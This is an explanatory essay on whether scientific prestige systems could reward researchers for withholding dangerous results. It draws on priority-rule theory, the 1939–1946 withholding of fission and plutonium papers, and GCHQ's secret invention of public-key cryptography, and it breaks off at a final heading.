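# Can scientific prestige systems reward researchers for choosing not to publish?

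## How scientists earn credit, and the ways a result can be withheld

Scientific credit is the recognition researchers get from other scientists for a result. It comes as citations, awards, jobs, funding and reputation, and nearly all of it follows publication. Some results could help people do serious harm, such as a way to make a virus deadlier or a method for breaking a widely used code. Such work is usually called dual-use research, meaning that its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A researcher who withholds a dangerous result may benefit everyone else, but usually gives up the credit for it. Whether scientific institutions could reward this restraint depends on how they give credit now and how much of the restraint they can see.

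### The priority rule

Credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it public first. This convention is called the priority rule. In the classic account of it, published in 1957, the American sociologist Robert Merton described priority disputes involving Galileo, Newton, Hooke, Lavoisier and Faraday. He quoted the French scientist François Arago, who held that "about the same time" proves nothing, because priority may depend "on weeks, on days, on hours, on minutes."

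Merton had earlier described the underlying bargain, in which a discovery belongs to the scientific community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Vale and Hyman, in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, split this bargain into two steps. In the first, disclosure, the scientist shares data, methods and interpretation in a permanent, dated form. In the second, validation, other scientists check the work, repeat it, cite it and build on it. Reputation, grants and promotion come from validation, which can take years. No one inspects laboratories to find out what scientists have discovered, so hiring committees and prize juries rely on the public record of validation, which doesn't exist for an undisclosed discovery.

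In practice the rule is a little less strict than Arago made it sound. Vale and Hyman point out that several groups have often shared credit for a discovery despite publishing at different times. They also note that Darwin and Wallace had the idea of natural selection independently, but Darwin became better known because of the mass of evidence in *On the Origin of Species*.

Philosophers have since asked how the priority rule affects a scientist who cares only about credit. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explained the rule as a way to spread researchers across competing projects so that society benefits most. He later argued that it also gives scientists a reason to keep unfinished work secret, so that rivals can't use it, and then to publish everything once they make the discovery. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*,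 disputes that the rule gives them a reason for secrecy. ("Communism" is Merton's word for the norm of sharing results.) In his model, scientists race through a project whose stages they must finish in order, and each stage carries some credit. Whoever finishes a stage can publish it and claim the credit, or withhold it and get a head start on the next one. The time a stage takes is random, and a scientist's chance of finishing next equals her speed divided by the combined speed of everyone in the race.

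Suppose, for example, that two equally fast scientists are working on a problem with two stages, each worth 1 unit of credit, and one of them has just finished the first stage. If she publishes, she gets 1 and has an even chance at the second stage, so she expects 1.5. If she holds back, she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before her rival finishes the first, which would earn her 2. Otherwise the rival publishes the first stage, and she has only an even chance at the second. Her expected credit is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. If the rival also holds back, both choices give her 1.5, so in this example holding back never does better than publishing. Heesen shows that an incentive to share exists for any number of scientists, even if their speeds differ, as long as credit and speed are related in a way he calls proportional credit.

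The two philosophers disagree about half-finished work, but they agree that the rule leads scientists to publish a finished discovery immediately. Strevens wrote that at this point the interests of the scientist and of society are in complete alignment, which is true of most discoveries but not of dangerous ones. In both accounts, scientists lose no credit if a discovery causes harm.

### Five kinds of restraint

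"Withholding" covers several quite different acts, and they differ in how much they leave for anyone to reward.

| Kind of restraint | What the researcher does | What a committee can see |
|---|---|---|
| Not doing the work | Drops or declines an experiment | Nothing, unless the researcher announced the decision or left a proposal on file |
| Never publishing | Finishes the work and keeps it private | Nothing, unless someone trustworthy holds a dated copy |
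| Delaying | Publishes after a wait | The paper, and the length of the wait if a dated record exists |
| Redacting | Publishes with specific details removed | The paper and the gap in it |
| Restricting access | Gives the sensitive part only to chosen people | A public description, and perhaps a record of who received the rest |

The top two rows are the difficult cases. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) mentions stories about researchers who destroyed their virus stocks after a surprising and potentially hazardous result. The stories may well be true, but a committee cannot tell a scientist who destroyed something dangerous from one whose experiment failed or who made the story up.

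A further problem with rewarding scientists for declining to do the work is that most were never going to do it. Imperiale and Relman (2017), in *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, say unequivocally that no one should try to make a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Almost every virologist has refrained from that experiment, so all of them would qualify for a prize for refraining. Such restraint becomes visible when people publicly commit to it in advance. A large group of American microbiologists did so in mid-1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research (splicing together genetic material from different sources) until they could settle its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the research.

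The ways of withholding in the bottom three rows leave more to examine, but in the United States they depend largely on voluntary cooperation. Imperiale and Relman explain that a 1985 presidential directive gives the government two ways to treat fundamental research: classify it or leave it unrestricted. Redaction and restricted access fall in between. A federal advisory board conceded in 2016 that the government has no authority to order redactions in a paper it does not own or control. So authors and editors, who gain from publishing, usually make the decision.

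### What waiting costs

If being first is worth 1 and being second is worth 0, a researcher with a finished but dangerous result can get 1 by publishing today. If she waits, perhaps so that others can prepare a defence, there might be a 50% chance that a rival publishes in the meantime and takes the credit. Waiting would then halve her expected credit to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, while the benefit would go to other people.

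In a crowded field, even a short delay carries a substantial risk that a rival will publish first. On Heesen's assumption about random finishing times, one rival who needs a year on average has a 50% chance of publishing within about eight months. With two such rivals, there is a 50% chance that at least one will publish within about four months.

There are two ways to change the sum. One is a dated deposit, a record lodged with a journal, academy or registry that proves who had a result and when, without making it public. Some physicists who withheld papers on nuclear fission during the Second World War kept their dates in much this way. If committees give full credit for the deposit, the researcher gets 1 whether or not a rival publishes, and loses nothing by waiting. If they give a scooped depositor only part of the credit, say 0.6, then waiting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and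 the expected loss falls to 0.2. The shared credit that Vale and Hyman describe has a similar effect even without a deposit, so 0.5 is the loss under the strictest reading of the rule.

The other way is to reward restraint separately. A flat award of 0.5 to everyone who waits brings the expected total back to 1, although those who aren't scooped end up with 1.5 and those who are end up with 0.5. An award given only to the scooped has to be worth 1, since someone who waits is scooped half the time.

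The credit lost through permanent silence is much harder to replace. A deposit fixes the date of a discovery but does nothing to validate it, because outsiders can't repeat or cite a sealed paper. If neither a researcher nor her rivals ever publish, she gets no credit from the ordinary system, even with a reliable time stamp. All of her credit would have to come from a separate reward, and someone competent would have to read the secret work to judge its worth.

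### Why hiding a result is harder than it looks

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Several of his subtypes bear on decisions to withhold a result. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable reader can work out the details, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public, which can show an attacker that it is worth pursuing.

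Redaction works fairly well against a data hazard but does little about an idea hazard, since the redacted paper still contains the idea. A prize for withholding a result could itself be an attention hazard, because the prize citation would have to describe roughly what the winner withheld. The committee would also need evidence of the restraint, and others can see much of that evidence too. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the secret is valuable. Lewis and colleagues add that a public dispute over whether a result should have been published advertises the result and rewards people seeking notoriety or citations.

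Another problem is that one researcher's silence doesn't stop others from publishing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members can each take a step alone, such as publishing. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each makes some error in judging the step's value. The member who most overestimates its value acts, and so decides for the whole group. If each of N members has probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. For five laboratories that each have a 10% chance of wrongly publishing, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

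The same formula gives a rough idea of what rewards could achieve. If one of the five laboratories is certain to stay silent, the chance of publication falls only to 34%. If every laboratory's chance of publishing is halved, it falls to 23%. A reward that reaches everyone who could publish therefore reduces the risk more than a large one for a single conscientious group. But if competition for credit raises each laboratory's chance to 20%, the total rises to 67%. The curse can occur without selfishness, but Bostrom and colleagues suspect that it may be worse in science now than ever, partly because honours and prizes go to those who were first. These calculations assume that the laboratories decide independently. Groups that read the same journals and talk to each other will tend to make similar decisions, which lowers the totals.

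Bostrom and colleagues propose that each member become more reluctant to act alone as the group grows, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. They concede that it is not at all clear such deference would have done good on balance in the past, since much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds its case on that concession. The objection is fair against a general rule of conformity. It is weaker against withholding a recipe for a weapon, because the historical record includes whistleblowers and dissidents of every kind, and because, as Bostrom and colleagues reply, people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well.

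### Few reasons to hold back, and some good reasons to publish

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, observed while preparing a set of biosecurity working groups for 2019 that academic incentives and prestige encourage researchers to publish, while few incentives exist for holding back a result that may be dangerous. It suggested a seal of approval for careful researchers as one remedy. NTI did not measure this, but others who study the problem share its judgment. Lewis and colleagues note that tenure committees seldom reward researchers for deciding not to publish a paper. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, expect voluntary restraint to fail some of the time, partly for this reason and partly because scientists often lack the security knowledge to judge the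 risk. They cite the 2005 paper in *Science* on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The federal advisory board voted unanimously for publication, and the journal's editor said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

Scientists have few incentives to withhold results, partly by design, because withholding has drawbacks. The most basic is that other scientists can't check a withheld result, and a claim that something is dangerous can be as wrong as any other. Too few scientists repeat each other's work even when results are published. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication by giving runners-up little or nothing.

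Withholding a result can also hamper defence. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that adding an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus had enabled it to kill mice vaccinated against the ordinary form. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and some experts thought the paper should never have been published. The Australian government leaned towards publication because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could follow. According to Lewis and colleagues, some experts credit the paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and with prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues still think that such a result should have to meet a stricter standard before disclosure, given how bad a vaccine-resistant smallpox would be.

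Third, withholding a result hinders later work. Other scientists can't build on what they don't know about, so they spend time and money finding it again. Heesen even says that work nobody else can learn of isn't really science. In 1982, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences applied similar reasoning to national security. It preferred "security by accomplishment" to security through secrecy, reasoning that a country that shares its research freely will tend to stay ahead. It accepted that a few grey areas might call for limited restrictions.

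Withholding a result may still sometimes be justified. Suppose a laboratory found an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. Only someone who put scientific freedom above everything else would want the method published. Evans and colleagues, who raise this case, think a government could justifiably limit the information to people who need it to develop protection.

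## Nuclear fission, 1939–1946: withheld papers that kept their dates

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium, when a neutron hits it. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained it. Each split releases energy. If it also releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the process can keep itself going as a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb.

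In 1939 and 1940 a few physicists tried to stop their colleagues from publishing results that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. Their first attempt failed, but the second succeeded. In 1946 the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, printed papers it had held for years, with their original dates.

### The first attempt, spring 1939

Physicists competed for credit over fission from the start. In January 1939, Niels Bohr worked to protect Meitner and Frisch's priority while American laboratories hurried to confirm the discovery, as Stuewer (1985) describes in *Bringing the News of Fission to America*.

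The campaign for secrecy began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee with no job or home. He had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, had patented the idea, and had persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reports that leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought the reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind, and they suspected that he was after money. A scientist who asks for secrecy can easily seem to be protecting a private interest.

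In January 1939 Szilard tried to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" According to Szilard's taped recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940* (1960), Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it."

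By mid-March, Szilard's team and Fermi's team at Columbia had each found that fission releases neutrons, probably about two per split. That made a chain reaction look just possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the editor to delay printing them. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but Szilard and Edward Teller wanted secrecy, and Fermi agreed to go along with the majority.

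The only other group doing similar experiments was Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the team a proposal. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing until everyone was sure that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts. Szilard had suggested such private circulation in 1935. According to Weart, Szilard's 1939 plan added the use of journals to certify who had made a discovery first.

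A physicist who joined would temporarily lose public recognition but keep a dated claim and the attention of the people best able to judge the work. Joining also brought access to everyone else's results. Joliot's team had already reported in *Nature* that fission releases some neutrons, and Fermi thought this left nothing to hide. Szilard replied that Joliot would have to join if Columbia kept withholding its papers, because Columbia would see his results without sharing its own. Fermi wasn't convinced, and they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

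The plan quickly won support from two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to go along. A rival American group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to hold back future papers. John Tate, who handled nearly all important American physics papers as editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined. But even supporters worried about credit. Eugene Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac that the Americans were willing to wait but might lose out if scientists elsewhere published.

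### Why Joliot refused

Joliot's team discussed the cable at length. Weart pieced together their reasons from what they later recalled. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. He and his colleagues thought power stations would come much sooner than bombs. They also doubted that manuscripts passing around four countries could be kept out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

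The other reasons had to do with competition. If the team kept quiet and others didn't, the others would eclipse them. They doubted that everyone would stick to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Fermi had written to Joliot in early February that he was working on fission, and had not mentioned secrecy. If the French were not first to publish, they might also have trouble raising the money they needed to develop nuclear power.

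In mid-March the American press agency Science Service made things worse by describing the French discovery as a confirmation of one that the Carnegie group had announced in February. This was a mistake, since the Carnegie group had seen only the few neutrons that emerge seconds after a split, which can't sustain a chain reaction. Weart thinks it very likely that the French saw the release. In their first reply, the French called the proposal reasonable but too late, citing the Carnegie announcement. When Szilard explained the difference, Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now."

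We can't say how much of this was fear of being scooped. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American history of the bomb project, gives another explanation, that an American had sent a letter to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. But in both accounts Joliot had grounds to think the Americans weren't withholding their own papers, and a plan like Szilard's depends on each group trusting the others.

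A certified date would have protected Joliot's historical credit if everyone had honoured it, but it would have done much less for his funding. A team that wants money for industrial research this year needs results it can show people, and a manuscript locked in an editor's office is little help. Simple calculations in which a dated deposit fully replaces publication leave out this effect on funding.

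Pegram decided a few weeks later that Columbia should publish. He told Szilard that Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that a physicist there, Maurice Goldhaber, knew the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was out. Rabi was mistaken, because Szilard himself had told Goldhaber the results and pledged him to secrecy.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in America, Britain and Denmark had been ready to delay publication, but one team in Paris in effect decided for all of them by publishing. Physicists in Britain and Germany then wrote to their governments about uranium, and official research programmes followed.

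Weart says the plan came very close to succeeding, but that may be too generous. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that the possibility of a fission bomb was common knowledge in 1939. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. If Joliot had agreed, he would have kept a useful number out of print for a while, but the idea behind it was already widely known.

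### Szilard's case for compensation

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. By then, Szilard and Albert Einstein had written to President Roosevelt, who set up a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard hoped the committee would do something about secrecy, and when he wrote to Briggs he added a new element to his plan.

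Szilard wrote that holding back a paper was, for a physicist who had not yet made a name, "a sacrifice which he should not be asked to make" without compensation. He suggested supplementing the physicist's university salary, which he thought might require a special fund. Weart presumes that Szilard was answering objections from younger men at Columbia.

The argument was good because Fermi already had a Nobel Prize, and withholding one paper would hardly have changed what other physicists thought of him, while a graduate student might have had only one paper to withhold. But money is an imperfect substitute for reputation, since a supplement ends with the secrecy, while a gap in a young physicist's list of publications can affect every job application for years. Someone would also have had to decide which unpublished papers deserved a payment, and Szilard made his proposal to Briggs before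 any committee existed to read them.

The fund would also have been expensive for the time. The government's first grant for uranium research was $6,000, to buy graphite, and Columbia eventually paid Szilard $4,000 a year. In any case, the Briggs committee did nothing about secrecy. At a meeting in late April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

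In February, Szilard had sent the *Physical Review* a paper with detailed calculations on how to build a nuclear reactor from uranium and graphite, and asked it to delay printing. Weart presents this as an act of restraint, but in Szilard's own recollections it sounds more like a bargaining move. He told Einstein that he would publish unless the government both asked him not to and took some action on uranium. Einstein passed the message on, and the government called another meeting and asked Szilard to wait. Szilard's motives were good, but anyone with a dangerous paper could make the same threat, so a system that rewarded people for withholding would need a way to distinguish restraint from bargaining.

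### Four papers from the spring of 1940

In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons. The thesis was already in proof.

The next case was more important. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. Anderson and Fermi had measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low, so graphite (a form of carbon) would work. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret. Fermi thought the idea absurd and lost his temper. Then Pegram had second thoughts and asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied.

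Historians have attached great importance to this figure. Later in 1940 German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and gave up on carbon. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart infers that if Fermi had published, the Germans might have gone back to carbon, and the course of the war might conceivably have been different.

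That is an inference about something that didn't happen, and there is evidence against it. According to Ord, Soviet scientists published correct findings in the *Physical Review* in 1940 on graphite as a moderator, and the countries that needed them seem not to have noticed. A paper with Fermi's name on it would probably have had more readers. But the Germans also used an inefficient layout for their reactor experiments until February 1945. In 2015 the researcher Katja Grace studied Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

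In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238." Nearly all natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot be used as bomb material. Turner worked out that when this isotope absorbs neutrons in a reactor, it should turn by steps into a new element that would undergo fission. That element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official scheme existed, although none did. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper.

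Withholding the paper may have gained little time against Germany, where scientists had the same idea about two months later, in July 1940. But Soviet scientists learned of plutonium only in 1943, through spies.

The *Physical Review* published the fourth paper, a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, on 15 June. They had made element 93, now called neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons, which was the first step in the process Turner had described. They hadn't thought to withhold the letter because they hadn't seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. The countries that could have used the letter apparently overlooked it, and Soviet scientists read it three years later, after their spies had told them why it mattered.

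### Breit's committee

The protests helped a plan that Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already putting together. Breit had heard about the problem from Szilard and Wigner. As a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, he proposed that its research council set up a committee to control publication (Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, Weart to about the beginning of June). The council agreed, and Breit took charge of a six-member subcommittee on uranium. It worked like this:

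1. A journal editor who was unsure about a paper sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through the chairman of the main committee.
2. Breit usually posted it to the other members, who wrote back with their opinions.
3. Breit told the editor what they had decided. The editor printed harmless papers as usual and held the sensitive ones.
4. A limited number of researchers in the field could read the sensitive papers privately.
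5. Breit expected to publish the held papers eventually, as a book or in some other form. Each would carry its original date and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

Breit meant the original date to protect the authors' priority and the acknowledgment to reward them for waiting. The procedure also made their restraint easy to check, because the journal had the manuscript and its arrival date, and several competent physicists had read the paper. Nobody could later invent a dangerous discovery and claim to have suppressed it. Letters between Breit and Tate about the arrangement survive in the American Physical Society's *Physical Review records, 1940-1947*.

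One drawback was that the readers were also competitors. Breit worked closely with Fermi, Wigner and Harold Urey, who were all doing research on uranium, and they saw other people's results before the rest of the field did. Authors had to trust them not to take advantage. Breit chose the readers by reputation, without official clearance. In *Gregory Breit*, a 1975 interview with Weart, he recalled leaving Szilard, who had done most to start the effort, off the committee because some people were prejudiced against him. Breit also described his subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium.

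The scheme had no legal force, but Smyth reports complete cooperation. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier, but that the country was now more or less on a war footing. Within a year or two the committee had few papers left to read, because most American physicists had gone into war work.

Breit kept the word "uranium" out of his subcommittee's title, but outsiders could still easily see that a busy field was publishing less. TIME reported that the National Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Georgy Flerov saw that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished from foreign journals. According to a profile on the website Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists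 were working on a bomb, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one. Ord doubts that the Americans had any realistic way to avoid this.

### How the plutonium papers got their credit

The most important papers that the *Physical Review* held came from Berkeley. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes plutonium, element 94, as the only fundamental discovery of such importance that scientists have kept secret. McMillan left Berkeley in late 1940 and agreed to let Glenn Seaborg, a young chemistry instructor, continue his search for the element. Seaborg worked with Joseph Kennedy, another instructor, and Arthur Wahl, a graduate student.

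Seaborg's group wrote two letters to the *Physical Review*. The first, dated 28 January 1941, also had McMillan's name on it. It reported radioactivity that might come from element 94, but cautioned that more chemical experiments were needed to prove it. On the night of 23–24 February, the group chemically changed the new substance so that it separated from thorium. The second letter, dated 7 March, called it extremely probable that they had found the element. In *The Plutonium Story*, Seaborg (1981) says that the group imposed the secrecy on itself before it had any government support. One of the journal's editors held both letters until after the war.

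Because the letters were complete manuscripts, they preserved a date and also a record of how strong the evidence was in January and how much stronger it was by March. Priority disputes tend to depend on such details.

In his 1945 report, Smyth hoped that researchers whose papers had been withheld would get "proper professional credit" after the war. Tate took this up in March 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) draws on his correspondence, which had been stored in a back room at the journal. Tate had a list of 18 articles and letters on nuclear physics. All the authors had told him they favoured publishing, and he thought Smyth's report had already revealed anything sensitive in the letters. Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, agreed that more delay would only harm research. But he was worried about the public mood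 over spies, and told Tate to check with Richard Tolman, who had run the committee on declassifying the bomb project's work.

Tolman replied that such an article belonged to its author and that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anyone, though he thought a prudent editor would take advice and suspected that a few items might need cutting. Many of the papers, including both plutonium letters, came out in the April 1946 issue. *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946) appeared with the date on which the journal had received it and a note that it "was voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war." Breit had promised a warmer tribute to the authors' public spirit, but the date and the note give readers the two facts that matter for credit.

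Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on the transuranium elements, those beyond uranium, so five years of secrecy had not ruined their chances. The prize is weaker evidence that restraint is rewarded, because it also covered work that McMillan had published openly. He had announced neptunium, the first transuranium element, in the letter that caused the protests of June 1940. Publishing that letter did not hurt his standing, and he also shared the credit for the letter that the journal held back.

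### What Turner and the junior authors received

Kennedy and Wahl did not share the prize, although both had signed the two plutonium letters, and Seaborg credits Wahl with the major contributions to the early study of plutonium's chemistry. Secrecy does not explain this, since Abelson, who had published his work on neptunium straight away, didn't share the prize either. Seniority alone doesn't explain it, since Seaborg had been an instructor like Kennedy. Prize committees often leave out co-authors. The dated letters did at least put Kennedy's and Wahl's names on the discovery, and Los Alamos lists them with Seaborg and McMillan as the people who first isolated the element. Wahl also kept his claim to a secret report he wrote with Seaborg in March 1942, which proposed the name "plutonium". They published it in its original form in 1948.

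Turner seems to have done less well. The Princeton Alumni Weekly counted him among eight of Smyth's colleagues named in the official report, so his contribution was not forgotten. But by the time other scientists could read his prediction of a new element, experimenters had already made, identified and tested it. When Seaborg told the history of plutonium in 1981, he went from the discovery of fission to McMillan and Abelson's work on neptunium without mentioning Turner.

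Anderson delayed publishing his thesis at a stage when it would have counted for more than a paper did for Fermi. Weart mentions no compensation to him. Many young physicists later made careers inside the secret bomb project, which helped them in a way that the journal's date stamps could not, but nobody had offered Anderson such a career as a reward when he agreed to wait.

### Why it worked in 1940

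The field was small enough that Szilard or Breit could reach most of the important people by letter or through a mutual friend, and few laboratories had the equipment to do the experiments. The British and Germans had stopped publishing for their own reasons. In America, one journal handled nearly all the important papers, so its editor could spot sensitive work and officially record when it arrived.

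The war probably did more than either of these. The arguments for secrecy had hardly changed since the spring of 1939, when Fermi thought them absurd and Joliot rejected them. But by June 1940 the French army was in retreat, and physicists who disliked censorship accepted it. An academy that asked scientists to withhold papers in peacetime, over a danger many of them doubted, would be closer to Szilard's position in 1939 than to Breit's in 1940.

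The war also ended, so the authors waited only about five or six years, which is a long time for a graduate student but short enough for a career to recover. Hundreds of scientists on the bomb project had already used and checked the plutonium results in secret, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki was made with plutonium, so by 1946 nobody needed to take the discoverers' word for them. A method for making a dangerous virus would have no date after which it was safe to publish, and one hopes that nobody would demonstrate it.

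Even so, the *Physical Review* didn't have to defend the date on a sealed letter against a rival who had already published, because German scientists looked for plutonium but lacked a strong enough neutron source to find it. The physicists also couldn't have kept the arrangement going for long after the war. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that in the autumn of 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to determine the technical details of the bomb for themselves. None of them had worked on it, so none were legally obliged to keep quiet.

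## Cryptography and secrecy, 1970–1997: GCHQ's discovery and the NSA's voluntary review

In the early 1970s, three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, secretly worked out public-key cryptography, the technique behind most of today's internet security. American academics discovered it independently a few years later, published it and became famous. GCHQ had dated reports of the earlier work but kept them secret until 1997, so the reports helped its employees less than dated records had helped the discoverers of plutonium.

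GCHQ's American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), feared that open academic research on codes would make foreign messages harder to read. After a bad start involving threats and a secrecy order, it asked researchers to show it their papers voluntarily.

### What GCHQ found

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages used to need a shared key, and somebody had to carry it from one to the other. The key was a secret setting for scrambling and unscrambling the text. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* calls delivering keys the greatest problem in the field, and describes couriers moving tons of American government keys around the world every day. Public-key cryptography removes the need for couriers. The recipient makes a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and a private key, which unscrambles it.

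James Ellis of GCHQ assumed, like everyone else, that two people could not communicate secretly without first sharing a secret. Then he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, and the two speakers would need no shared secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work the same way. He proved in a few minutes that it could.

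Ellis's proof, written up in 1970, uses three enormous look-up tables, which the enemy can also have. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and the message to find an entry in the second table, and sends the entry back. The recipient looks up that entry and the original random number in the third table to find the message. If the tables are large and random enough, nobody else can work backwards to the random number. Nobody could build such tables, so Ellis had shown that a solution existed without finding a practical one.

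In 1973, about six weeks after he joined GCHQ, Clifford Cocks found a calculation that was easy to do and hard to undo. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he recalls that a colleague described the problem to him one afternoon and that he had the basis of a solution overnight. He had been studying number theory, so he thought of multiplying two large primes, which is much easier than recovering them from their product.

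In his scheme the recipient keeps the two primes secret and announces their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. With the primes 3 and 5, for example, N is 15. To send the message 2, the sender divides 2^15 (32,768) by 15 and sends the remainder, 8. The recipient then divides 8^3 (512) by 15, and the remainder is 2, the original message.

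The recipient's private key is the exponent 3. It works because 3 × 15 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 or by 4, the numbers one less than each prime. Anyone who knows the primes can easily calculate the key, but an eavesdropper who knows only N has to factor N first. Factoring is trivial for 15 and very hard for a number with many hundreds of digits.

Cocks's childhood friend Malcolm Williamson, who also worked at GCHQ, described a different method in January 1974 and later thought of a simpler one. In the simpler method, two people openly agree on a pair of numbers, say 2 and 11. One secretly chooses 3 and sends 2^3 = 8. The other secretly chooses 4, works out 2^4 = 16, and sends 5, the remainder after division by 11. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and again takes the remainder. Both get 4, which they can use as a key even though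 neither sent it.

GCHQ told its allies about the work but did not use it. Cocks says GCHQ concluded that the special hardware would cost too much, and he thinks this was correct at the time.

### A science that prefers not to publish

Ellis called cryptography "a most unusual science." Most scientists try to publish first, he wrote, because their work gains its value by spreading. Cryptography gets its value from limiting what adversaries learn, so its practitioners work in closed communities and normally reveal their secrets only for historical accuracy, once secrecy has no further benefit.

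This argument fits Ellis's own invention poorly. A public-key system is supposed to stay secure even when the enemy knows exactly how it works, and his proof assumes from the start that the enemy has the tables. Publishing it wouldn't have exposed British messages that used it, but it would have let other people protect their own messages, which was a harm from an intelligence agency's point of view.

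The three men worked for an agency that routinely kept its research secret, so the decision to publish was never theirs, whereas some physicists in 1940 chose restraint. Their case is therefore little evidence of whether a prize or a promotion would persuade a researcher who is free to publish to hold something back. It does show what happens to the credit for a discovery when the discoverers' claim becomes public decades late with good evidence.

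GCHQ had a small credit system of its own. Ellis wrote that he had "published" his proof in 1970, meaning in a classified report. Cocks told Chalkdust that people at GCHQ don't really mind whether a solution is theirs or a colleague's. But Ellis cared enough about credit to explain in his history that the simpler key exchange, which people had often credited to him because he had described it internally, was Williamson's.

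### Rediscovery, and the wait until 1997

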